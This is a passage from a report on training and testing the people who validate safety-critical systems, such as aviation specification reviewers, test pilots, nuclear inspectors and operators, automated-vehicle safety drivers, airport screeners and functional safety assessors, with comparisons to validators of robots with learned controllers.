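The project also showed how hard it is to validate a specification without knowing the reasons behind it. The old pseudocode described the basics of what TCAS did, but not why, so Leveson's group couldn't always tell a requirement from an accident of programming. Independent checkers who compared the two versions had the same trouble. Many of the discrepancies they found led to no change, because they were only peculiarities of the old code. The group even had to copy some errors and poor decisions into the new specification so that it would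 match equipment already in use. By then, the people in charge of TCAS were trying to reconstruct 15 years of decisions from old memos and colleagues' memories.

### Testing whether such notations are readable

Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson (2002) later measured readability more directly in *Investigating the Readability of State-Based Formal Requirements Specification Languages*. They gave specifications of aerospace systems to six graduate students in computer science and six in aeronautics. One part of the test presented the rules for an aircraft's speed mode as English text, logic formulas, diagrams of logic gates, and tables like those in the TCAS specification. The students had to find a rule, explain it, work out what would happen in a given situation, and edit the specification.

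Nine of the 12 ranked the tables as the most readable, and seven ranked the formulas last. But the group did well with all four formats, and their errors showed no clear pattern, except that four students made mistakes when they edited the formulas. So the evidence for tables is mainly that people preferred them, and preference was a poor guide to accuracy in the experiments on robot specifications and driving policies. Leveson had also helped design two of the languages the researchers based the test on. Zimmerman and colleagues call their results preliminary and planned to test the tables on more people.

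The results for hierarchies, which group related states together, are more worrying. All 12 students found the hierarchical version easier to read than the flat one, but half made errors with it that they did not make with the flat one, and didn't notice. A validator might feel they understood a neatly organised specification better when they understood it less well.

The computer scientists finished in about three hours and the aeronautics students in almost four, with similar accuracy. The researchers had expected the aeronautics students to benefit from knowing the aircraft systems. Familiarity with the type of notation apparently mattered more for finishing quickly, though knowledge of aircraft might matter more for spotting a missing requirement. None of the questions listed for the speed mode asked whether the specification was safe or suitable.

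The length of a specification is a further obstacle. *Making Formal Methods Practical* (Zimmerman, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2000) describes how aerospace students with little or no experience of formal specifications wrote one for a flight control system similar to that of the MD-11 airliner. They trained by reading a paper and a simple example, and the work took about eight person-months. They could understand the specification in reasonably sized parts, but it was difficult, if not impossible, to keep an accurate picture of the whole system in mind.

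### New rules for machine learning

DO-178C suits software in which engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement. Engineers can't trace a neural network's weights this way, so aviation authorities are developing separate rules.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work together with them (Level 2). Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation.

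In a 2026 paper on its approach, EASA expects evidence that an AI system works safely and reliably within its declared operating domain. The evidence includes robustness tests, performance monitoring, and controls on how developers select and label data and ensure the data are representative. A reviewer who has spent a career tracing code to requirements would need new skills to judge this evidence. For instance, they might have to decide whether a set of runway photographs includes enough wet runways at dusk.

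According to EASA's page on the proposal, it responds to the part of the AI Act that covers the design of high-risk systems. That part does not include Article 26, which requires the assignment of competent overseers. Machinery has a similar gap. It matters less in aviation because pilots and many other staff already need licences, although those licences were not designed to show that someone can assess a neural network.

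The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan rather than a set of requirements, and one of its areas of work is preparing the agency's own workforce. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which engineers train and then freeze, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in use. These terms avoid the ambiguity of "self-evolving" in the European machinery rules. The distinction matters for training because a reviewer can assess a frozen network before approval, but for one that keeps learning they also have to judge whether the operator's monitoring would detect a dangerous change.

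### How test pilots learn to judge an aircraft

A test pilot judges an aircraft much as a validator judges a neural network, by choosing what to try and observing how it behaves. In Europe, pilots need a special rating for the more demanding kinds of flight test. Applicants must already have a commercial licence, an instrument rating and at least 1,000 hours of flight time, 400 of them as pilot in command. They then take an approved course covering performance, handling, aircraft systems, test management and risk.

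The US Air Force Test Pilot School in California trains pilots and engineers together in a 48-week course. Students practise on many types of aircraft, including the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. Its computers can change how it responds to the controls, so an instructor can let students experience poor handling without putting them in a defective aircraft. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025) notes that the aircraft first flew in this configuration in 1992 and became an important part of the curriculum.

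Test pilots also learn to make their judgements comparable. On the Cooper–Harper scale, which dates from 1969, they decide in order whether they can control the aircraft, whether they can do the task adequately with a tolerable workload, and whether the aircraft needs improvement. They then score it from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). The task and its standards must be defined, so a general impression of the aircraft isn't enough.

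### Teaching test pilots about AI

In 2021, engineers fitted the X-62 with a system that lets autonomous software fly it, with a safety pilot aboard who can take over. The school has since added AI to its teaching. *Air Force Test Pilot School Collaborates with DAF-MIT AI Accelerator* (Epperly and Rodriguez, 2025) describes a two-week workshop at MIT in August 2025. Participants programmed and tested small robotic cars and applied machine learning to flight test problems, such as detecting unusual data. The first course had been at Stanford that February, and the school planned to alternate between the two universities so that every class would receive the training.

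The workshop takes up two weeks of a 48-week course in which students also learn test design, safety and aircraft systems. Teaching AI to people who are already learning to test is probably easier than teaching flight test to AI researchers in two weeks. Epperly and Rodriguez don't mention an examination or any measurement of whether participants became better at finding faults.

Some students have also worked on a learned agent from development to flight. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes Have Remy, a student project with Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works. The students helped develop an AI agent that evades missiles, tested it in an F-16 simulator and took part in its live trial. Defence Industry Europe reports that they also gave feedback on algorithms that measure how closely real flights match simulated ones. This is useful practice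 for a validator, because an agent that succeeds in billions of simulated missions may still fail if the real aircraft behaves differently.

The project is good education, but students who help to train an agent are not independent of it. A team that had no part in the training should make the final decision on whether to use the agent.

Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the school's research division ran two more test programmes, HAVE HEAT and HAVE HOLIDAYS, on the X-62 in April 2026. In HAVE HEAT, AI agents used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the aircraft towards another one. In one of the school's recent experiments, the X-62 made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School*.

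Even if all 27 had succeeded and been independent, the agent's true failure rate could be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. If only the eight flights count as independent trials, the limit rises to about 31%. The school's graduates will need to do this kind of calculation as well as fly the aircraft.

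## How does the nuclear industry train and test its checkers?

The nuclear industry tests some of its checkers on problems with known answers. Before people may inspect certain welds in an American nuclear plant with ultrasound, they have to find cracks in test pieces without knowing where the cracks are. This test measures their skill directly, while a degree or years of experience can only suggest it. The industry also has a standard method for deciding what to teach and has used formal specifications to check the software that shuts reactors down.

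### The systematic approach to training

Koželj (2011), of Slovenia's Jožef Stefan Institute, defines the systematic approach to training as a logical progression from identifying the tasks in a job to delivering and evaluating the training. It has five phases, illustrated here with an invented example from a control room:

1. **Analysis.** Specialists list the tasks in the job and what a person needs to know to do each one. One task might be recognising that a valve has stuck open.
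2. **Design.** They turn each task into an objective that they can test, such as "identify a stuck valve from the instruments within two minutes".
3. **Development.** They write lessons, simulator exercises and tests to match the objectives.
4. **Implementation.** Instructors teach the course and test the trainees.
5. **Evaluation.** The organisation finds out whether the training worked and revises it.

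The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, also lists five elements but divides them differently. It separates testing trainees from evaluating the programme, which is based on how trainees perform back at work. A trainee can pass every test and still do the job badly if the analysis left out an important task.

In a guidebook for power plants, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) called it inappropriate to base training on experience alone. An operator may work for 20 years without facing a serious accident, so experience is a poor guide to handling one. The IAEA's method for developing training takes a lot of work, and its *Use of a graded approach* (2025) covers how to scale the method to the facility or activity.

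According to slides from the ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, the process is incomplete without the evaluation phase. Evaluation would be the hardest phase to carry out for robot validators, because a validator may have a good record only because the approved robots never encountered the situations in which they fail.

### How reactor operators earn and keep a licence

Reactor operators watch a largely automated system and intervene when necessary, much as a robot's supervisor does. In the United States, each operator needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). NRC (1998) describes the parts of the initial examination and who is responsible for them.

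| Part | What it covers | Who writes it | Who conducts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written test of fundamentals | Reactor theory, thermodynamics, components | NRC | The plant's owner |
| Written test for one site | The plant's own systems and procedures | The owner, with NRC approval | The owner |
| Simulator test | Running the plant in normal and abnormal conditions | The owner, with NRC approval | NRC |
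| Walk-through | Individual tasks around the plant | The owner, with NRC approval | NRC |

Applicants must pass the test of fundamentals before they can take their site's test. According to FindLaw, which reproduces the regulations, the operator's written examination samples 14 subjects. According to CustomsMobile's *Written examination*, the questions for senior operators, who direct the others, come partly from the learning objectives in the plant's training programme and partly from its procedures and reports of past incidents. The job analysis therefore shapes the examination as well as the course.

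Letting a company write its own employees' examination creates a conflict of interest. The NRC limits this by approving the questions and grading the simulator test itself. Under its rules, the NRC can also refuse to let a company write the examination, in which case the NRC prepares and grades all of it.

Licensed operators have to keep passing written examinations and an annual operating test. The NRC normally accepts the company's word that they have passed, but according to FindLaw it may give the tests itself. Simulator training and operating tests became part of this requalification in 1987, according to the Federal Register (1994). For plants licensed under Part 53, a newer part of the regulations, the eCFR requires companies to keep the examination papers, the answers, the grading and a record of any extra training in an operator's weak areas. An auditor can use these records to check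 whether standards have fallen.

Companies overseeing robots under Article 26 of the AI Act will have no comparable examination to give. Copying the nuclear one would also be difficult, because nuclear operators practise on a simulator of a plant that changes slowly, while a robot's supervisor may train with one version of a neural network and have to oversee another after the next update.

### Why ultrasonic inspectors take blind tests

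An ultrasonic inspector sends sound waves into metal and looks for echoes from cracks, but the shape of a weld also produces echoes. According to NRC's *The Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII*, the industry first tried to make inspections reliable with detailed rules. The 1970 code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) prescribed how to calibrate the equipment, which angles to use and what to record. Employers certified their own inspectors under guidelines that did not require refresher training.

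Experiments in the 1970s then showed that ultrasonic procedures were less reliable than experts had believed, and inspectors in the field missed large cracks that had already begun to leak. In the early 1980s, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tried to improve inspections by training teams to recognize echoes from flaws, telling them to evaluate every signal above the background noise and giving them more effective probes. Blind tests afterwards showed that the teams had hardly improved.

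The NRC also sponsored a comparison of seven field teams on specimens with implanted cracks. The teams did worst with cast stainless steel, and their estimates of crack depth bore little relation to the true depths.

The industry therefore moved from prescribing a method to testing the result. Appendix VIII of the ASME code, published in 1989, lets companies choose how they calibrate their equipment, provided they write the method down and it passes the test. This "performance demonstration" covers the procedure, the equipment and the inspector. The procedure has to find every flaw in a large set, typically 30 or more, before individual inspectors take a shorter test with it. An inspector's failure is then easier to interpret, because the company already knows the procedure can find the flaws.

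The shorter test does not replace training. Its designers assumed that candidates would already be properly trained and well practised, so the test only needed to screen out those who had not acquired the skill. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, notes that the codes also require written examinations and minimum hours of training and experience.

### Pass marks and false calls

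The designers described an inspector with two numbers: the probability of detecting a crack, and the probability of reporting a crack in sound metal, known as a false call. If an inspector has probability p of detecting each of M cracks and must find at least C of them, the chance of passing is the binomial sum

P(pass) = Σ (M choose k) pᵏ(1 − p)ᴹ⁻ᵏ, for k from C to M.

The table applies this formula to three pass marks from the scheme and one that its designers rejected.

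| Cracks the inspector must find | Chance of passing if p = 50% | If p = 80% | If p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 (rejected) | 19% | 74% | 98% |
| 5 of 5 | 3% | 33% | 77% |
| 8 of 10 | 5% | 68% | 99% |
| 14 of 20 | 6% | 91% | Over 99% |

A five-crack test that allows one miss passes nearly a fifth of the poor inspectors, but allowing no misses fails almost a quarter of the excellent ones. A test with more cracks separates good inspectors from poor ones much better, but the test pieces are expensive and each candidate needs more time.

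These pass marks need a limit on false calls, because otherwise a candidate could pass by reporting a crack in every length of weld. Suppose a test has ten cracked lengths and 20 sound ones, and allows three false calls. A candidate who finds 95% of cracks but also reports cracks in 30% of sound lengths has about an 11% chance of passing. With a false-call rate of 10%, the chance rises to 86%.

The American Welding Society (AWS) combines the two measures in an examination for inspectors of bridges and other structures. The score is R = ½(1 + D − F), where D is the share of flaws detected and F is the rate of false indications. Candidates need an R of at least 0.90, a D of at least 0.87 and an F of no more than 0.15. Someone who reported flaws everywhere would have a D and an F of 1 and score only 0.5.

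The nuclear test is easier than real work in one respect. According to the NRC, makers of test blocks avoid or remove harmless welding flaws in the lengths that contain cracks. Candidates report only cracks, so the test barely measures how well they distinguish a crack from an acceptable flaw nearby.

### What the pass rates show

Many experienced candidates fail. The table gives results from 2011 to 2014 for inspectors who worked by hand, from Cumblidge and D'Agostino's *Calculating Inspector Probability of Detection Using Performance Demonstration Program Pass Rates*. Candidates could try three times a year, which was not part of the original design.

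| Test | Candidates | Passed first time | Passed within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stainless steel, no stress corrosion cracks | 60 | 48% | 80% |
| Stainless steel with stress corrosion cracks | 65 | 63% | 82% |
| Requalification on stress corrosion cracks | 110 | 57% | 83% |
| Ferritic steel | 125 | 50% | 81% |
| Welds with a reinforcing overlay | 44 | 73% | 86% |
| Welds joining different metals | 16 | 81% | 100% |

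The pass rate does not show how skilled the candidates are. Half would pass an 8-of-10 test if each of them could detect 74% of cracks, but half would also pass if 50% of the candidates were perfect and the rest found nothing. Retests help distinguish these cases. After three attempts, the total who had passed would reach 87.5% if all the candidates were equally skilled, but would stay at 50% if half of them could find nothing. The real totals lie between these two figures, although some people who failed didn't try again.

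Cumblidge and D'Agostino, who work for the NRC, estimate that inspectors detect roughly 75% to 85% of cracks in the laboratory. They consider this estimate cautious because some candidates may have failed for making false calls, which the data do not include. But the estimate also depends on the pass mark, which they had to assume was 8 out of 10 for most of the tests. With that mark, a 50% pass rate would imply a detection rate of 74%. With a mark of 14 out of 20, it would imply only about 67%.

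Retests also let more weak candidates through. Someone who detects half the cracks has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires finding at least 8 of 10 on the first attempt, but about a 15% chance of passing within three attempts. Cumblidge and D'Agostino calculate that if a fifth of the candidates were this weak, they would make up about 3% of the inspectors in the field.

For stress corrosion cracks, which grow where metal is under tension in a corrosive environment, inspectors have to pass the test again every three years. Some of the test pieces came from real reactors. Inspectors who had already passed did slightly worse than newcomers, and Cumblidge and D'Agostino conclude that inspectors are at best maintaining their skill. They also argue that failing a retest does not cast doubt on a person's earlier inspections, since a competent inspector can easily fail by chance. This is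 reasonable, but it also means that a single pass is modest evidence of a person's skill.

EPRI's *Nondestructive Evaluation* (2008) found similar pass rates in blind tests around the world and suggested annual practice or training as an alternative to stricter requalification. In a related test on power station pipe welds, EPRI (2026) still reports a pass rate of only 47% in a well-controlled laboratory.

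Inspectors can also pass the laboratory test and then miss cracks in the plant. At North Anna in Virginia, workers preparing a weld for repair found five cracks that inspections had missed. Investigators often cite human error in such failures, and the NRC has begun to study how field conditions differ from test conditions.

### What a blind test for robot validators would measure

Robot validators seem to have no established test of this kind, so the design described here is inferred from the nuclear test. Candidates would receive a mixture of acceptable and faulty controllers without being told how many were faulty. Examiners would score missed faults and wrong rejections separately. Candidates with affirmation bias would then have a low detection rate, and those who rejected controllers indiscriminately would have a high false-call rate.

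Such a standard looks demanding when applied to the experiments on formal specifications. Suppose a candidate had to catch at least eight of ten invalid rules while wrongly rejecting no more than three of 20 valid ones. A candidate who matched the 2024 participants' average of 65% on both valid and invalid rules would have about a 1% chance of passing.

For a formal specification, the candidate should also have to supply a counterexample, since a correct verdict may be a guess. For a neural network, examiners could train the robot with a planted fault, such as the wrong reward, and let candidates choose which rollouts to watch. This would test how well they search for failures as well as how well they recognise them.

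Examiners can plant only faults they have thought of, and the worst fault in a household robot may be one that nobody anticipated. Implanted cracks have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Using faults from real incidents would help, as the cracked pipes from old reactors did. The test should also include odd but harmless behaviour, which the nuclear test blocks lack, because a validator has to decide whether strange behaviour matters.

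### The Darlington shutdown software

In 1982, the Canadian utility Ontario Hydro decided to put all the decision-making logic of the shutdown systems at its Darlington plant into software. No Canadian plant had done this before, and the utility and the regulator had no settled procedure for approving such software. Serious doubts later arose about the software and its documentation, and the utility only then turned to formal methods to convince the regulator that the code met its specification.

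David Parnas, a software engineer who advised the regulator, promoted a method based on tables. He later described how four teams divided the work. One wrote the requirements as tables, and another worked out from the code what each part did and put that into tables too. A third compared the two sets of tables, and a fourth audited the results. People who had not read the requirements were less likely to read their expectations into the code.

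In an invented example of the comparison, the software has to shut the reactor down when the pressure exceeds 10 units, and should not cancel the shutdown until the pressure has fallen below 9.5.

| Pressure | Requirements table | Table derived from the code |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | Shut down | Shut down |
| 9.5 to 10 | Keep the previous decision | Do not shut down |
| Below 9.5 | Do not shut down | Do not shut down |

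A test that raises the pressure steadily from a normal level would not reveal the mistake. The previous decision in the middle range would be "do not shut down", so both tables would give the same answer. They differ only when the pressure has exceeded 10 and is falling again. A reviewer comparing the tables row by row sees the difference immediately, and can also check that the rows cover every possible pressure without overlapping.

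The reviewers had to validate the requirements document before they compared the code with it. In 1990, they walked the regulators through the results. *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods* calls the exercise "successful but painful". It reports that the regulators concluded that the software was safe to use but that the utility should redesign it to make it easier to maintain.

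According to slides from the Software Quality Research Laboratory (2005) at the University of Limerick, an inspection at a nuclear plant found 218 discrepancies after six years of careful testing, and only one more error was found in the next 15 years of use and changes. The slides do not name the plant, but an inspection 15 years before 2005 fits Darlington. A discrepancy is not necessarily dangerous, as the regulators' verdict shows, and the slides do not give the number that were. Still, the figure suggests that careful readers with a narrow question can find many discrepancies that testing misses.

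For the redesign, engineers used tables from the start. According to Lawford and Wassyng, custom tools turned the tables into theorems, and a program called PVS helped prove them for most of the functional requirements. In a separate process, the engineers also used tables to verify the code against the design.

The proofs relied on a model with four sets of variables: the physical quantities the system monitors, the readings the software receives, the outputs it sends, and the physical quantities the system controls. The distinction between physical quantities and readings matters because software can respond correctly to a wrong reading. If a sensor reads 9 when the pressure is 11, a proof about the software alone would not reveal that the reactor keeps running when it should shut down. Someone who knows the sensors has to judge whether the model describes them properly.

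Darlington is more encouraging than the experiments with volunteers, but its reviewers had a different task. They worked in teams, over a long period, on a system whose purpose was clear, and they spent most of their effort on verification. The discrepancies and proofs don't show how well one person could judge whether a set of requirements was the right one.

### How Finnish engineers use model checking

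Computers can now do more of the work of comparing a design with its requirements. Since the late 2000s, Antti Pakonen and colleagues at VTT, Finland's national research centre, have used model checking on the control logic of Finnish nuclear plants and have reported design errors that other checks had missed. Plant engineers usually draw this logic as a diagram of blocks, such as AND gates, OR gates and timers, that pass signals to one another. An analyst turns the diagram into a model and writes the requirements in temporal logic, and the software then searches the model's possible states for a violation.

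Take a simplified requirement that whenever the water level is low, a pump eventually starts:

G(low level ⇒ F pump on)

The model checker might return a counterexample in which the level is low and an operator holds the stop button down indefinitely. The analyst then has to decide what the result means. The logic may be wrong, because a low level should override the button. The requirement may be wrong, because operators need to be able to stop a damaged pump. Or the model may allow something that cannot happen in the plant. Only an engineer who knows the plant can choose between these explanations.

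A raw counterexample is a long list of signal values, so VTT's researchers developed tools that replay it on the diagram. An engineer can watch the signals change and trace a wrong output back to its cause. This suits people who already read such diagrams every day, and they don't have to search for a counterexample themselves, which volunteers did badly. They still have to think of the requirement.

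### Are nuclear regulators ready to assess neural networks?

The NRC trains and certifies its own reviewers and inspectors through formal programmes that cover the regulations, agency processes, best practice and the procedures for each position (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2025). The agency could add a qualification in machine learning to these programmes. Its strategic plan on AI for 2023 to 2027 includes building a workforce that is proficient in AI, but it does not set a test that reviewers must pass.

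In September 2024, the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. They acknowledged that it is very hard to calculate how often an AI component will fail, and advised developers to design the surrounding system so that a failure would not have serious consequences. A reviewer then needs to know less about the network itself, but must be able to judge whether the safeguards around it are independent of it.

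No regulator in these three countries appears to have accepted a neural network for a reactor safety function such as shutdown. Applications that help people inspect a plant are closer to use. At a meeting in January 2025, Seuaciuc-Osorio (2025) presented *AI/ML for Core Shroud and Core Barrel UT Analysis*, which covers EPRI's work on using machine learning to detect flaws in welds inside a reactor and measure the flaws' length. The meeting's agenda also included a discussion of how the ASME code should address AI (NRC, 2025).

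The nuclear industry has an advantage over most robot developers in testing neural networks because it already owns test pieces with known flaws. It could give a network the same kind of blind test that inspectors take, but with many more samples, as long as none of the test pieces were in the network's training data.

It would also have to test the person and the network together, because the result depends on how they share the work. Suppose the network flags 95% of cracks and an inspector recognises 90% of the cracks they examine. If the inspector looks only at what the network flags, the pair will detect 85.5% of cracks, fewer than the 90% the inspector would find alone. If the inspector examines all the data and either of them can report a crack, the pair will detect 99.5%, as long as they do not tend to miss the same cracks.

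## What do other safety-critical professions teach their checkers?

A person who shares the work of checking with a machine has to stay alert even though the machine is usually right. Companies that test automated cars on public roads depend on test drivers, also called safety drivers, to watch the road and take over when the automated driving system makes a mistake. Few established jobs are closer to supervising a robot with a learned controller.

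### Test drivers and the crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber relied on the test driver to prevent a collision in an emergency like this. The driver had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond in time.

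Lack of training doesn't explain the crash. Uber's training lasted at least three weeks and included written and driving tests. On a closed track, trainees faced motorised dummies crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The driver had since completed the same route 73 times with the system in control and received an award for her overall performance. The NTSB ruled out her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors.

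It blamed her distraction, which it called a typical effect of automation complacency. People who supervise a reliable machine tend to watch it less closely. Research cited in the report found that they are more likely to miss a failure when failures are rarer, so a test driver's job gets harder as the car improves.

Uber had cameras facing its drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash. The checks that did take place caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy in under a year. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each car.

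When it resumed testing, Uber brought back the second person, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera system that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds. It also kept the car's original emergency braking on. Volvo, which made the car, simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements and found that this braking would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but its results suggest that a second safety system might have helped more than another week of training.

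### How companies select and train test drivers

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a voluntary best practice the following year. AVSC (2019) describes training in stages:

| Stage | What it involves | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Three years' driving experience, no recent serious violations, interviews about attitude | Driving assessment and drug test |
| Basic driving | Vehicle handling, evasive manoeuvres, defensive driving | Written and practical tests |
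| Automated system | Sensor limits, scripted scenarios, planted faults | Written test and closed-course assessment |
| First public driving | Supervised trips in increasingly complex traffic | Verification by experienced staff |
| Continuing work | Refresher courses and briefings on software changes | Periodic re-evaluation |

AVSC recommends choosing drivers who are interested in new technology but expect it to fail. During training, instructors make the system malfunction or run it in a degraded state so that drivers learn to recognise the signs. They do this only on closed courses or in simulators.

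Drivers also learn what has changed in the software before driving with it, and their re-evaluations cover the current version. This is a sensible way to handle retraining, but the document sets no pass marks or minimum training hours. Faults planted in a lesson can't test vigilance very well if the driver knows that one is coming.

The main technical guidance for the job is J3018, SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020). It covers test drivers inside the vehicle but not those who supervise it remotely. A notice about the standard, SAE's *J3018* (2020), says the revision was meant to incorporate AVSC's best practice.

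As of March 2024, the California Code of Regulations' *Autonomous Vehicle Test Driver Training Program* required manufacturers to train their test drivers, including on the technology, and to send an outline of the training to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The Code also required manufacturers to certify each driver to the DMV, so employers vouched for their own employees.

California's DMV finalised new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. Truck News' *California sets rules for testing, deployment of autonomous trucks* reports that manufacturers must test with a safety driver and then without one before they apply to deploy. Each phase requires 50,000 test miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The rules also set training requirements for remote drivers. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* reports that at least 26 other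 states are less prescriptive. The Teamsters union is challenging the rules on driverless trucks in court, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*.

The mileage requirement ensures some experience but proves little about safety. If a car covered 50,000 miles without a dangerous failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate, by the 3/n rule, would be about one per 17,000 miles. American drivers have a police-recorded crash about once every 500,000 miles.

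### Airport screeners and rare threats

Airport X-ray screeners also look for threats they almost never find. If a screener misses a real weapon, nobody may ever know, so ordinary work gives them little feedback. Airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. After the screener decides whether to stop the bag, the software shows that the threat was fake and records whether the screener noticed it.

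Planted threat images give each screener practice, feedback and a measured detection rate during a normal shift. The nuclear industry's blind tests also use planted faults, but inspectors know when they are being tested. EU aviation security rules (Regulation 2015/1998) require screeners to keep practising, either on the job with threat images, under certain conditions, or through at least six hours of classroom or computer-based training and testing every six months.

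Checkers need such practice because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Someone who watches rollouts of a robot that fails once in a hundred runs may miss failures for the same reason.

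Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found a likely reason in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*. When targets became rare, people could still distinguish them from harmless objects but wanted more evidence before reporting a target. For example, a hypothetical screener who stops any bag that looks moderately suspicious might catch 84% of threats and wrongly stop 16% of harmless bags. If the screener raises their threshold and stops only highly suspicious bags, with no change in eyesight or knowledge, a standard model predicts that they will catch 50% of threats and wrongly stop 2% of harmless bags.

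The higher threshold for flagging a bag keeps mistakes to a minimum because almost every bag is harmless, but it is a bad choice if missing a bomb is far worse than searching a suitcase. The affirmation bias in the 2023 specification experiment might partly reflect a similarly high threshold for calling a specification invalid, though rarity can't have caused it, because half of those specifications were invalid.

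In the 2007 experiments, several attempts to change people's thresholds failed, but short periods of retraining with many targets and full feedback worked, and people kept the better threshold for a time after targets became rare again. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) then tested 125 newly trained American screeners in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. The screeners did three blocks with few threats and no feedback, one block with feedback in which half the bags contained threats, and a final block with few threats.

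They detected more threats in the block where threats were common, and did better in the last block than in the first three. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because they completed the blocks in that order, but the result agrees with the laboratory experiments. A company could try this with people who review robot rollouts by starting each session with a short set full of known failures.

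Other experiments show the limits of practice. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening* (2004), McCarley, Kramer and colleagues had people search for knives in images of cluttered bags over five sessions. The participants improved, but eye-movement recordings showed that they had become better at recognising knives, not at searching the bags. Their performance dropped when the researchers introduced unfamiliar knives. Validators who practise on planted robot faults may likewise get better at recognising those faults without getting better at searching for them.

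A high score on inserted images also can't show that a checkpoint is secure. In 2015, American news media reported that undercover investigators had taken mock weapons and explosives through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body scanners and searches, so they don't measure how well people read X-rays. But they show the value of testers who invent their own ways of getting through instead of choosing from a library of images.

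Threat projection could be easier to adapt to recorded robot runs than to live supervision. A company could mix videos of known failures into the rollouts that a validator reviews, whereas it would be unsafe to make an automated car swerve at random to test whether its driver was paying attention. If the validator caught 40 of 50 planted failures, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would be about 66% to 90%. The planted failures would have to look like real ones, or the validator might learn to recognise the editing.

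### Functional safety assessors

Screeners and test drivers judge events as they happen. A functional safety assessor judges a written argument, backed by analyses and test results, that a system will carry out its safety functions reliably enough. The system might be a factory's emergency stop, a car's brakes or a railway signal.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. It requires everyone with safety responsibilities to be competent for their duties, taking account of their training, knowledge, experience and qualifications. For assessors, it also sets a minimum level of independence that rises with the SIL:

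| Level | Familiar, simpler design | New or complex design |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | A different person | A different person |
| SIL 2 | A different person | A different department |
| SIL 3 | A different department | A different organisation |
| SIL 4 | A different organisation | A different organisation |

A neural network would be a strong reason to use the right-hand column, at least until a company had experience with similar designs.

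ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, is less strict about independence. Even for the most dangerous functions, the assessor can work for the manufacturer, as long as the department that developed the product doesn't control the assessor's management, resources or release authority. The manufacturer must also ensure that people have sufficient skills for their responsibilities, but it decides what is sufficient.

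The European rail software standard EN 50128, which EN 50716 replaced in 2023, defines a role called "validator" and lists the abilities it requires. A validator must understand the setting in which the software will run, work out what evidence the intended use requires, and combine different kinds of evidence to judge whether the software is fit for its purpose. This is close to what a robot validator does, but the standard doesn't provide a test of these abilities.

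Private organisations offer the usual certificates. For example, to get the Functional Safety Engineer certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, engineers need relevant work experience, take a course lasting a few days and sit a written examination. The Certified Functional Safety Expert examination, from another scheme, also includes longer case-study problems. These examinations mainly test whether candidates know a standard and can apply it. Employers most need to know what share of the flaws in a realistic safety argument a candidate would find, and the examinations don't measure this.

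Qualified people can miss such flaws. In 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and that QinetiQ had approved the work without checking it properly. Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

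This assumption resembles affirmation bias, but in a high-stakes professional setting. A second organisation on the project did not correct it. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) lists common reasoning errors for people who review safety arguments but may have no training in logic. A reviewer with this list might be quicker to question the step from "the robot never failed on dry floors" to "the robot is safe on any floor".

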